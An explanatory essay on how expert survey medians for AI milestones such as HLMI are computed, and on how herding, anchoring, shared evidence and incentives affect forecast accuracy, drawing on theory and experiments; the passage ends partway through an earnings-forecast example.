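# Expert survey medians as forecasts of technological milestones, and herding among the experts surveyed

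## What a survey median is and what can make experts agree

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected answers to a survey about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues the year before. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used the answers to calculate a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The same calculation on answers from the summer of 2022 had given 2060, so the date moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months.

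A survey median is the middle answer when respondents' answers are put in order or, loosely, any single middle date that comes out of a survey. Few readers will go through thousands of answers, so they see the median instead, in sentences like "Experts expect human-level AI by 2047."

Such a date may reflect many separate judgements whose errors roughly cancelled. It may instead reflect the events of the year the respondents had all just lived through, which included the launch of ChatGPT and two much-publicised open letters on AI safety, or a date that some of them already had in mind. The first survey in the series, in 2016, led to the sixteenth "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, so respondents to later rounds could well have seen the earlier result. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account,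 gives 2042 for a later round, which researchers answered in December 2024.

### Two dates with one name

Suppose three respondents, Anna, Ben and Carla, each have a curve of probability against year. Anna's curve reaches 50% in 2035, Ben's in 2045 and Carla's in 2090. The survey median, in the strict sense, is the middle of these years, 2045.

The other method first takes the mean of the three probabilities for each year. This produces an aggregate distribution, one curve for the whole group, and its headline date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

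| | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2045 | By 2055 | Own 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 55% | 58% | 65% | 2035 |
| Ben | 30% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 2045 |
| Carla | 5% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 2090 |
| Mean of the three | 28% | 35% | 40% | 50% | |

Carla's low numbers keep the average low, so the aggregate doesn't reach 50% until 2055, ten years after the middle of the three people's own dates. If Anna still reaches 50% in 2035 but becomes certain that the machine will exist by 2040, the average for 2040 becomes (100 + 40 + 10) / 3 = 50%, and the aggregate date moves from 2055 to 2040. The strict median is still 2045 because nobody's 50% year has changed. It depends only on which of the three dates is in the middle, while the aggregate also depends on how confident each person is.

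The 2047 figure is the aggregate kind, although Grace and colleagues call it the "median year". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use much the same term in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and gives the median of the raw answers. Half of the respondents had to name the number of years until HLMI reached a given probability, and their median answer for 50% was 20 years, or about 2043.

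The 2047 figure includes the other half of the respondents, who gave probabilities for set years instead and whose answers implied later dates. The 2043 figure excludes them, so the gap between the two isn't purely a result of averaging. For the half who named years, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years, so that group's aggregate is earlier than its middle answer.

A few huge answers have little effect on either kind of median, whereas the mean answer to the same question was about 1,310 years. But a median doesn't show the spread. Adamczewski found that the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years, and he recommends against reducing the results to a single year if possible.

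### Herding and its look-alikes

Herding means moving one's stated forecast closer to other people's than the information in their forecasts justifies. For example, suppose three friends guess how long a drive will take. Two have never done it and say five hours. The third does it every month and knows it takes three hours, but says four and a half to avoid seeming odd.

Some people have reason to anti-herd, which means moving their stated forecast away from the consensus to stand out. Suppose the winners of an office sweepstake on a football match split the pot, and everyone else has written 2–1. A colleague who also thinks 2–1 is the most likely score may still write 4–0, because they would not have to share the pot if they were right.

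Anchoring means adjusting too little from a number one has already seen or given, and it can happen without anyone else's influence. For example, a builder who promises a kitchen in six weeks and then finds rotten joists might revise to seven weeks, when a fresh estimate would have been ten. If the number is a colleague's guess or the headline figure from the last survey, anchoring can look exactly like herding.

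Experts can also agree because of shared information, which is evidence that all respondents have. If a hundred commuters carry umbrellas because they heard the same weather forecast and the day stays dry, they have all made the same mistake without copying each other.

Agreement alone can't separate these cases. A little algebra makes the problem plain. Write each person's stated forecast as

stated forecast = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × consensus,

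where *w* is the weight that the person puts on the consensus. Suppose the respondents' own estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 years and everyone uses *w* = 0.5. The stated forecasts then have a standard deviation of 5 years. A second panel in which nobody looks at anybody else, so that *w* = 0, but whose members have all read the same papers and whose own estimates therefore vary by only 5 years, produces exactly the same spread. Anti-herding muddies things further. It can make *w* negative, which widens the spread, so a panel of people who share their evidence and like to stand out may resemble a panel with varied evidence and no such taste. To tell them apart, an analyst needs something besides the final answers, such as what people thought before they saw anyone else's number.

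The right value of *w* isn't zero either. Suppose a researcher's own evidence points to 2040 and a colleague says 2060. If the colleague has equally good evidence from separate work, the sensible estimate is 2050. Moving ten years towards the colleague's view isn't herding, because a researcher who wants to be right should do it.

Suppose a researcher's own estimate is 2040 and three colleagues say 2060. If each did separate work of the same quality, the researcher should move to 2055, the average of all four estimates. If all three colleagues took the date from one report, they count as one source, and 2050 is the sensible answer. A researcher who moves to 2055 anyway has moved too far, perhaps in good faith. So whether a move counts as herding depends on where the colleagues' numbers came from, which an outside analyst rarely knows.

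Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, and they argue that consistency across "independent methods" strengthens the signal. The agreement does strengthen it, but probably by less than the number of methods suggests, because the researchers, traders and modellers were all watching the same systems improve.

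AI researchers don't agree very closely. Sarma and colleagues remark that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions. The published chart of the 2023 results shows a narrow band around the aggregate curve. Grace and colleagues caution that the band is narrow because the large sample gives a precise estimate of the *average* view, and that individual predictions had not converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

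A spread that wide shows that the experts didn't all copy one number. They may still have moved their answers partway towards a familiar date, since an enormous spread cut in half is still large. Nearly all of them could also be wrong in the same direction, however widely their answers vary.

### Accuracy, comparison and independence

A survey median raises three separate questions: whether it is accurate, whether it beats the typical respondent or a simple trend, and whether the respondents formed their answers independently. Answering one does not answer the other two, so evidence of herding does not show that a median is wrong, and evidence of independence is not a reason to trust it.

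Suppose five experts predict that a milestone will arrive in 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2100, and it arrives in 2030. The median forecast, 2045, is 15 years late. That is better than the average individual error of 24 years, but it is still a poor forecast. If a straight line through past data had given 2034, it would have been closer than any of the five. These errors are the same whether or not the experts compared notes beforehand.

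Imitation can also lead a group to the right answer. If passengers all follow the one person who has read the departure board, they will get on the right train.

A forecast can be inaccurate and still be better than a rival, so evaluating experts means asking both whether they were right and whether they were the better guide. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, but had still done better than superforecasters, the generalists whom researchers select for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. This is one commentator's scoring.

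Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their survey respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They also note that the answers differ so much that only a limited number can be near the truth, and that apparently unimportant changes in wording shift the results substantially. However, they cite the finding that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are not.

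That reply addresses the disagreement better than the effect of wording, because averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. If a question's wording pushes everyone's answer later, the average moves later too, however many people respond.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Judging a probability forecast takes more than one event. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen, and the same goes for her other probabilities.

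The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and is perfectly calibrated if half of the events come true. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated without being informative. The Brier score rewards both.

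A survey median such as "a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047" will, on its own, get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not HLMI exists by then, so the score can't show whether the forecast was good. Scores for other points on the aggregate curve do depend on the outcome. Grace and colleagues also reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which will score 0.01 if HLMI doesn't exist by the end of that year and 0.81 if it does. A large batch of 50% dates can also be tested together, because about half of the milestones should arrive by their dates if the forecasts are well calibrated.

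### Why milestones are hard to learn from

An economist who forecasts quarterly growth gets four results a year. Statisticians revise the figures, but people broadly agree on what they measure. If her forecasts run half a point too high, she and anyone who relies on her can find out and correct for it.

A machine learning researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 will see only one outcome, possibly after retirement. That is almost no evidence about calibration, because an event that happens is compatible with a forecast of 30% as well as one of 90%. Whatever experts know about AI systems, they can have no track record at predicting this particular event, and Sarma and colleagues count this among the most important limits of such surveys.

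Smaller milestones help somewhat. The 2023 respondents also dated 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment processing site, with around 250 estimates for each. Several of the dates fall within a few years of the survey. But a single advance in language models can settle several tasks at once, so they aren't 39 separate tests of anyone's judgement.

It isn't always obvious when a task counts as done. AI Impacts defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year if it chose to. A task may therefore be feasible even if no laboratory has tried it, so somebody has to judge whether one could succeed.

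For broader milestones, experts also disagree about whether the milestone has already been reached. In early October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press account, reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about the field, but its respondents disagreed even though they were answering the same question and had been given the same definition. Experts who can't agree on whether AGI exists now will not be able to agree on whether a forecast of its arrival came true.

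A forecasting question can be resolved by having the experts vote on the outcome later. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for a question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A comment under the post *Introducing LEAP* gives the institute's current wording of the result: the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say that AI in 2030 most closely matches a "rapid" progress scenario. The institute had earlier reported the figure as the probability of that scenario, and changed the wording after criticism. An expert who answers the question as worded has to predict colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress, and so has a legitimate reason to consider what everyone else believes.

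## Theory: why averages beat individuals, and why forecasters imitate or exaggerate

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel, and they cancel less the more alike they are. The error correlation, *r*, measures this similarity. It is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

### How many independent forecasters a panel is worth

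Let *n* forecasters each have errors with variance *s*² (the square of the standard deviation), and let every pair of them have error correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors has two parts:

- Each forecaster contributes *s*², which makes *ns*² in total.
- Each forecaster also pairs with *n* − 1 others, and each pairing contributes *rs*², which makes *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² in total.

The average is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *n*²:

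variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

Independent forecasters have *r* = 0, which leaves *s*²/*n*. A correlated panel is therefore exactly as precise as a smaller, independent panel of this size:

equivalent number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For a panel of 1,714 people, the size of a large AI survey, an illustrative *r* of 0.2 gives an equivalent number of 1,714 / (1 + 1,713 × 0.2) = 1,714 / 343.6, or about five.

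| Panel size | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,714 | 1,714 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The equivalent number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at *r* = 0.2 the last 1,614 people add almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits of this kind for information sources in general.

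If each person's error has a standard deviation of 10 years, the error of the average of 1,714 independent forecasts has a standard deviation of about three months. If the errors are correlated at *r* = 0.2, it is about four and a half years. An ordinary margin of error for a survey this big would be close to the three-month figure, because it describes only how well the sample measures average opinion.

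The formula also leaves out any bias that all the forecasters share, which averaging can't remove. If a whole field dates milestones eight years too late on average, the expected squared error is the variance plus 64, the square of that bias.

### The error of the mean and the spread of the forecasts

The variance formula describes what happens over many questions. There is also an exact relation for a single question, whatever the forecasts and the outcome:

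squared error of the mean = average individual squared error − dispersion

Dispersion here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. For example, three people might forecast 2030, 2040 and 2060 for a milestone that arrives in 2035.

- The individual errors are 5, 5 and 25 years. Their squares average (25 + 25 + 625) / 3 = 225.
- The mean forecast is 2043.3. The squared distances from it average 155.6.
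- The squared error of the mean is 225 − 155.6 = 69.4, which is the square of 8.3 years.

Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, call this the Prediction Diversity Theorem. It is an identity, so it holds even if the forecasters are dishonest or incompetent. Whenever forecasts differ, the squared error of their mean is smaller than the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

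The identity doesn't hold for the median. In the example, the median is 2040, with a squared error of 25, so it beats the mean. But the median can also do worse than the average individual, which the mean never can. If two people say 2040, one says 2100 and the milestone arrives in 2100, the median is off by 60 years, while the average individual error is only 40. The headline figure from a survey is usually a median, so it lacks the mean's guarantee.

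The mean's advantage can also be smaller than it looks. If the milestone in the first example had arrived in 2025, all three forecasts would have been too late, by 5, 15 and 35 years. The average individual error and the error of the mean would both have been 18.3 years. The mean would still have a lower squared error, but only because squaring gives the 35-year miss so much weight. For the mean's error in years to be smaller than the average individual error, some forecasts must fall on each side of the truth. Soll, a decision researcher, calls this "bracketing" in Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, and says it requires people with different information, training and approaches.

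Under the identity, a panel's members can move closer together without making the panel less accurate. If the three forecasters each move halfway to their mean of 2043.3, dispersion falls from 155.6 to 38.9, and the average individual squared error falls by the same amount, from 225 to 108.3. This copying makes the individual forecasts more accurate on average but doesn't move the mean, so the mean's squared error is still 69.4.

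### Copying last year's number

The result is different when people copy a number that newer evidence has made outdated. In a partial-adjustment model, the consensus in the herding formula is an old one, such as the result of the last survey, and *w* is the weight on it. Suppose the last survey gave 2060, and the private views behind it also centred on 2060. New systems then come out, and private views move to a mean of 2040. With *w* = 0.4, the published mean is 0.6 × 2040 + 0.4 × 2060 = 2048, so the survey shows only twelve years of the twenty-year shift in private views.

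The spread of the forecasts also shrinks. If private views have a standard deviation of 10 years, the stated forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 years. The panel therefore looks more united than its members are, even while its published forecast is out of date.

If private views stay the same, the next round uses 2048 as the old consensus and gives 2043.2, and the one after that gives 2041.3. If private views instead keep moving five years earlier between rounds, the published mean settles about 3.3 years behind them. This kind of herding would therefore produce a run of revisions in the same direction. Anchoring would too, since a respondent who sticks too closely to her own last answer also puts an old number into the formula.

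Lagging isn't always bad for accuracy. If the milestone arrives in 2040, the private views were right on average and the published mean is eight years off. If it arrives in 2050, the private views are off by ten years on average and the published mean by two, because people had overreacted to the new systems and staying close to the old number offset most of that error.

This model requires little more than an earlier number that respondents can see or remember. They don't have to answer in sequence, give their names or have anything to gain from their answers.

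### Information cascades

Copying others can also be sensible for each person and still leave the group badly informed. In 1992, Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, described how this process, called an information cascade, can happen even if everyone only wants to be right.

In a simple model, experts announce, one after another, whether a technology will arrive by 2040. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each expert has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. An expert who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced follows her own piece.

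1. The first expert's evidence points to yes, so she says yes. Everyone can tell what her evidence was.
2. The second expert's evidence also points to yes, and he says so.
3. The third expert's evidence points to no. But she can infer two pieces of evidence for yes, against her one for no, so she says yes.
4. The fourth expert realises that the third would have said yes whatever her evidence was. He learns nothing from her answer and faces the same two yeses that she did. He says yes as well.

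Every later expert is in the same position as the fourth, so a hundred people may all say yes based on two pieces of evidence. If the first two experts disagree, their answers cancel and the process starts again with the third. Each pair of experts has a 4 in 9 chance of starting a correct cascade and a 1 in 9 chance of starting a wrong one, so one cascade in five is wrong. If the same hundred experts had written down their own evidence in private, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

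Ferderer and Freedman describe the behaviour in this example as rational for the individual but inefficient for the group, because the evidence that people ignore never reaches anyone else.

A cascade can occur only if experts answer in sequence and each sees the earlier answers. It is also much more likely when the answers are crude. An expert who can only say yes or no hides her doubts when she says yes. If the third expert could give her probability, she would say 67%. She would have said 89% if her own evidence had favored yes, so the fourth expert could infer that it favored no, and her information would not be lost. A date can reveal doubts in much the same way, so respondents who give dates are less prone to a complete cascade than people who vote or decide whether to invest. They can still give earlier answers too much weight.

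### Reputation and the pull towards the consensus

Forecasters may care about looking competent as well as being right. Scharfstein and Stein modeled this in 1990 with two people who make investment decisions in turn while an employer tries to judge their ability. Able people tend to see the same evidence because it reflects something real, while less able people see noise that is unrelated from one person to the next.

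In a simplified model, half of all forecasters are good and half are poor. Two good forecasters always reach the same answer, which may still be wrong, while a poor one in effect flips a coin. Suppose an employer doesn't yet know the outcome and assumes both forecasters report what they believe. The employer should put the chance that the second forecaster is good at 60% if she agrees with the first and 33% if she doesn't. She therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet if her own evidence points to a different answer. If she agrees and both turn out to be wrong, the employer may think they were just unlucky.

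Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, explain that the second person to answer in Scharfstein and Stein's model ignores private evidence, and that later work got the same result without assuming that able people see similar evidence. The model applies only when people answer in sequence, the second person sees the first answer, and the answers are named, since an employer can't promote or sack an anonymous respondent.

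Concern for reputation can also influence a forecaster who answers without seeing others' forecasts. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) examines forecasters who answer simultaneously and whose audience later compares their forecasts with the outcome. If public information points to 2060 and a forecaster's equally reliable private evidence points to 2040, her honest forecast is the average, 2050.

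If the forecaster says 2050 and her audience believes she is honest, it will infer that her private evidence pointed to 2040. She expects the milestone in 2050, so she expects that evidence to look ten years too early. She would rather the audience thought her evidence had pointed to 2050. An honest forecaster whose evidence pointed to 2050 would have said 2055, so she says 2055. She moves towards the public view to make her private information look better than it is.

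Shading forecasts works only while the audience is naive. Once people expect it, they stop taking forecasts at face value. According to Marinovic and colleagues, a forecaster who cares only about reputation can then credibly tell her audience which side of the public view her evidence lies on, but not how far away it is. Her forecast becomes vague rather than too close to the consensus. They also mention a report in *The Economist* that London dustmen, who presumably had no professional reputation to protect, had done surprisingly well at forecasting economic variables, though this anecdote is weak evidence about the effect of reputation.

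This version applies if forecasters and their audience share a public expectation, the audience knows who made each forecast, and the outcome arrives soon enough to affect someone's reputation, even if no one sees anyone else's forecast. The condition on timing is easy to meet for next year's growth but hard for a milestone decades away.

### Prizes and the push away from it

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) showed in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that a prize for the best forecast can instead lead forecasters who agree completely to publish different numbers.

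Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that growth next year has a 20% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 3%. The press will give publicity worth $100,000 to whoever is right, split equally if there are several winners. If everyone forecasts 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting $1,000, which is worth $500 on average. Someone who switches to 3% has only a 30% chance of being right but wouldn't have to share, so she can expect $30,000. Others also switch, until 20 people forecast 1%, 50 forecast 2% and 30 forecast 3%. Each can then expect $1,000 and has no reason to switch again.

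A reader of these forecasts would wrongly conclude that the forecasters disagree. If their pay had depended only on accuracy, all 100 would have given the same number, again without anyone herding. So the spread of a panel's forecasts depends partly on how its members are paid. Their mean forecast is still 2.1%, which is what they all expect. In Laster and colleagues' model, the mean also stays unbiased when forecasters are rewarded for both accuracy and publicity, provided that high and low outcomes are equally likely.

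Their forecasters have identical information and know what the others are forecasting. Ottaviani and Sørensen dropped both assumptions and still found exaggeration. A small move from her honest best estimate, away from the public view, barely lowers a forecaster's chance of being right but noticeably reduces the number of people she would share the prize with, so she exaggerates. In the example where the public view is 2060 and her own evidence points to 2040, the mathematics in Marinovic and colleagues implies that a forecaster who cares only about the prize will say about 2047.6 instead of her honest estimate of 2050.

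Both versions need a reward for rank, and therefore a way to identify the winner. Real forecasters may want both a prize and a good reputation. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives and find that forecasters are honest only if the motives exactly offset each other. Forecasters herd when the concern for reputation is stronger and exaggerate when the desire for the prize is stronger.

They also warn against reading herding off a narrow spread, since honest forecasters with weak private evidence will rely mostly on what everybody knows.

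### When honest forecasters share evidence

Even when forecasters are honest, their average forecast gives too much weight to the evidence they have in common. Palley and Soll (2019) describe this problem and propose a remedy in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*.

In a hypothetical large panel, every member has read the same report, which forecasts 2060 for a milestone that will actually arrive in 2040. Each member also has separate evidence of the same quality, with independent errors, and sensibly gives it the same weight as the report. The separate evidence averages out at about 2040 across the panel, so the mean forecast is about 2050.

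Someone who could see all the evidence would make a much better forecast. With 100 members there are 101 pieces of evidence, including the report, so the report should get a weight of 1/101, which gives a date a little after 2040. In the members' average it gets a weight of one half, because every member used it. Neither adding members nor taking the median helps, since the forecasts cluster around 2050. Any members who have only the report to go on will forecast 2060 and make the average worse.

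In the variance formula, the error correlation is 0.5 because half of each forecast comes from the same report and half from separate evidence. However large the panel gets, its average is no more accurate than the average of two independent forecasters.

The problem arises even if members answer in secret, at the same moment, with nothing to gain, because they have all read some of the same material. Anonymity can remove some reasons to herd, but it doesn't remove the influence of that shared reading.

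A prize can improve the average because forecasters who exaggerate give more weight to their own evidence, which the average otherwise underweights. The table uses the same example, with a standard deviation of 20 years for the separate evidence. The weights come from the combined model in Marinovic and colleagues. Forecasters on the exaggerating panel care only about the prize, and those on the herding panel care about reputation twice as much as would keep them honest.

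| Panel | Weight on own evidence | Mean forecast | Average individual squared error | Dispersion | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 0.37 | 2052.7 | 214 | 54 | 161 |
| Honest | 0.50 | 2050.0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Exaggerating | 0.62 | 2047.6 | 211 | 153 | 58 |

Herding and exaggerating do about the same harm to individual forecasts, but herding makes the mean worse and exaggerating makes it better. This assumes that the forecasters' separate evidence is right on average. If it all errs in the same direction, giving it more weight may increase the error of the mean.

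Palley and Soll's remedy, called pivoting, is to have each person also predict the average of the other respondents' forecasts. A member whose own forecast is 2050 will expect the others' separate evidence to centre on 2050 too, but she knows that they have also read the shared report, so she predicts that their average will be 2055. The panel's mean forecast is therefore five years earlier than its mean prediction of the others, and this gap shows the direction in which the report is shifting the forecasts.

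The simplest correction moves the mean by the gap, from 2050 to 2045. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, moves it by twice the gap, to 2040. In this example, 2040 is exactly right only because the report and each person's own evidence are equally reliable. Rilling proves that, in a large panel that fits the model, moving the mean by twice the gap never increases its expected squared error, but moving it further sometimes does.

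He also tried the correction on data from twelve earlier experiments, with tasks such as estimating calories and predicting basketball results. It beat the plain mean in all twelve, while the median did worse than the mean in ten. But the correction requires an answer to the second question, so nobody can apply it afterwards to a survey that asked only for dates.

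## Experiments: what happens when people see others' estimates

In theory, seeing other people's estimates can make a group's average more or less accurate. Experimenters can test which happens by controlling who sees those estimates and comparing the group's answers with the known correct answers.

### Closer together but hardly more accurate

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 ETH Zurich students in separate cubicles, twelve to a session. Each student answered six factual questions five times, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Between attempts, the students saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, the average of all twelve answers on another two, and everyone's individual answers on the last two. They earned more the closer their answers were to the truth, and nothing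 for answers more than 40% off. They were not paid for matching or beating the others.

The first answers were very lopsided. The true number of murders was 198 and the median answer was 170, but a few wild guesses pulled the ordinary mean up to 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured each group's error with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, so that a guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. The geometric mean for the murder question was 174.

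When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved much closer together. Their groups' error fell only slightly, and the fall was not statistically significant in every test. The truth also tended to lie nearer the edge of the range of answers. Lorenz and colleagues scored a group 6 if the truth lay between its sixth and seventh highest answers and 0 if it lay outside the range. Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about one point. Yet students who saw those answers gained confidence relative to students who did not.

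The groups' estimates didn't get worse, though the paper's title may give that impression. Dispersion fell and the groups' error didn't rise, so the identity linking these quantities to the average student's squared error implies that the latter fell. The change hurts people who use the range of answers to judge how uncertain they should be, because a narrow range was weaker evidence that the truth was nearby after the students had seen each other's numbers.

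### When influence helps the group

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a similar experiment online with groups of 40. Thirteen of the groups formed decentralised networks, in which everyone had four contacts. Each person answered alone, then revised twice after seeing the average of their contacts' answers. The questions included how many candies a jar held and what percentage of a crowd wore hats. People in eight control groups could revise their answers but saw nobody else's.

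The table gives the results, in standard deviations of the first answers.

| | Decentralised: first answer | Decentralised: third answer | Control: first answer | Control: third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The error of the mean fell in 12 of the 13 decentralised groups, which wouldn't happen if everyone copied their contacts equally strongly. Becker and colleagues found that people with less accurate first answers tended to revise them more, even after allowing for how far those answers were from their contacts' answers.

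Suppose a jar holds 100 candies and four people guess 100, 100, 180 and 220, for a mean of 150. If all four move halfway to 150, the mean is still 150. If the two accurate people keep their guesses and the others move halfway, the guesses become 100, 100, 165 and 185, and the mean falls to 137.5. So the group's mean can become more accurate if the people who know more also change their guesses less. That seems plausible for candies in a jar, but it is less clear that researchers with more accurate views about the distant future know that their views are more accurate.

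Becker and colleagues also tested a centralised network in another 13 groups. One person saw the average of everyone else's answers, and the others saw only that person's answer. When the central person's first answer lay on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the mean's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it lay on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Choosing a better person for the centre could not have fixed this, because accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on the next.

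Everyone sees the same well-publicised date from an old survey, so it is more like the estimate of the person at the centre of a network than the estimates of four contacts. Whether it helps depends on which side of current opinion it is on.

### Why the two results differ

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, people's estimates converged, individuals became more accurate on average, and the group's error fell, though the fall was clear only in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Their groups were more than three times as large as those in the other experiment, which makes a small improvement easier to detect.

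The questions also differed. Most people can look at a picture and have some sense of how good their guess is, whereas many of the Zurich students got the order of magnitude wrong. People who can't tell that they are far off have less reason to revise their estimates more than others do.

The effect also depends on what people see. Lorenz and colleagues showed some students the ordinary mean, which was above the truth on every question, while the geometric mean was below it. Seeing the ordinary mean therefore pulled students up towards the truth, which may explain the slight improvement. On other questions, the same feedback might have pulled them away from it.

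Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depended heavily on the shape of the first answers. Groups did better when a few people had more influence than the rest if those answers had a long tail of very high guesses, and better with more equal influence if they didn't. A few enormous guesses can pull an ordinary mean far above the truth. Giving extra weight to one person usually brings it back down, because that person is unlikely to be the one who guessed wildly.

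Answers about AI have such a tail, but the effect can do little to improve a survey that reports a median instead of a mean.

### Answering one after another

People in both experiments answered independently before seeing others' estimates. Frey and van de Rijt tested what happens without that first step in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (2020). Their participants chose between two answers, such as 1939 or 1940 for the year Germany invaded Denmark. Some could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer, and others could not.

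The main comparison uses 25 questions that most people get right on their own, asked in eight laboratory sessions. The majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when participants had no information about earlier choices, but in only 160 when they had it, even though the average individual did better with the information. Cascade theory predicts this pattern.

Frey and van de Rijt found that people in online groups of up to 100 eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but that wrong majorities persisted on difficult ones.

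The result changes on questions that most people get wrong when they answer alone. In the online groups of 100, the majority was right on 9% of these questions when people answered independently and 30% when they could see earlier choices. The laboratory results differed in the same direction, but the difference could have been due to chance. So if most experts in a field share a mistake, some influence from the few who don't could help.

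Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland found that people copied more on harder tasks and in larger groups. Predicting when machines will outperform everyone at everything is very hard, and the field being surveyed is large. But survey respondents give dates or probabilities instead of choosing between two answers, and they don't see the other answers in their own round.

### Earnings forecasts with the consensus hidden

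Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. Users forecast one after another, and until late 2015 a page for each company showed them the current consensus and everyone's forecasts. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied 38,115 of these forecasts by 2,516 people, a third of them financial professionals. The website recorded whether each user had viewed the page before forecasting.

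Da and Huang found that individual earnings forecasts were more accurate when people made them after looking at others' estimates. But the average of the forecasts made without looking was more accurate than the average of the others for 59% of earnings announcements.

However, people chose whether to look, and those who looked may have known less about the company to begin with. In mid-2015, Da and Huang therefore got Estimize to hide the consensus and the other forecasts from randomly chosen users, for randomly chosen companies. These blind users could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts. The researchers paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by another user who could see the full page. They had 103 announcements with at least 15 such pairs each. The two groups of forecasters had similar records and included the same share of professionals.

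Individual forecasters who could see the page were more accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share. Yet the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth in 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report that the probability of this happening by chance is below 0.0001, but treating each announcement as a coin toss gives about 0.02. That is still decent evidence, but much weaker than the published figure implies.

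#### How individuals can get worse while the consensus gets better

Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share, and four people forecast in turn. In the blind version each person reports her own estimate, and in the open version she averages it with the consensus so far.

| Forecaster | Blind forecast | Consensus she would see | Open forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | none | 120 |
| Second | 80 | 120 | 100 |
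| Third | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Fourth | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| **Average forecast** | **100** | | **107.5** |
| **Average individual error** | **15** | | **7.5** |

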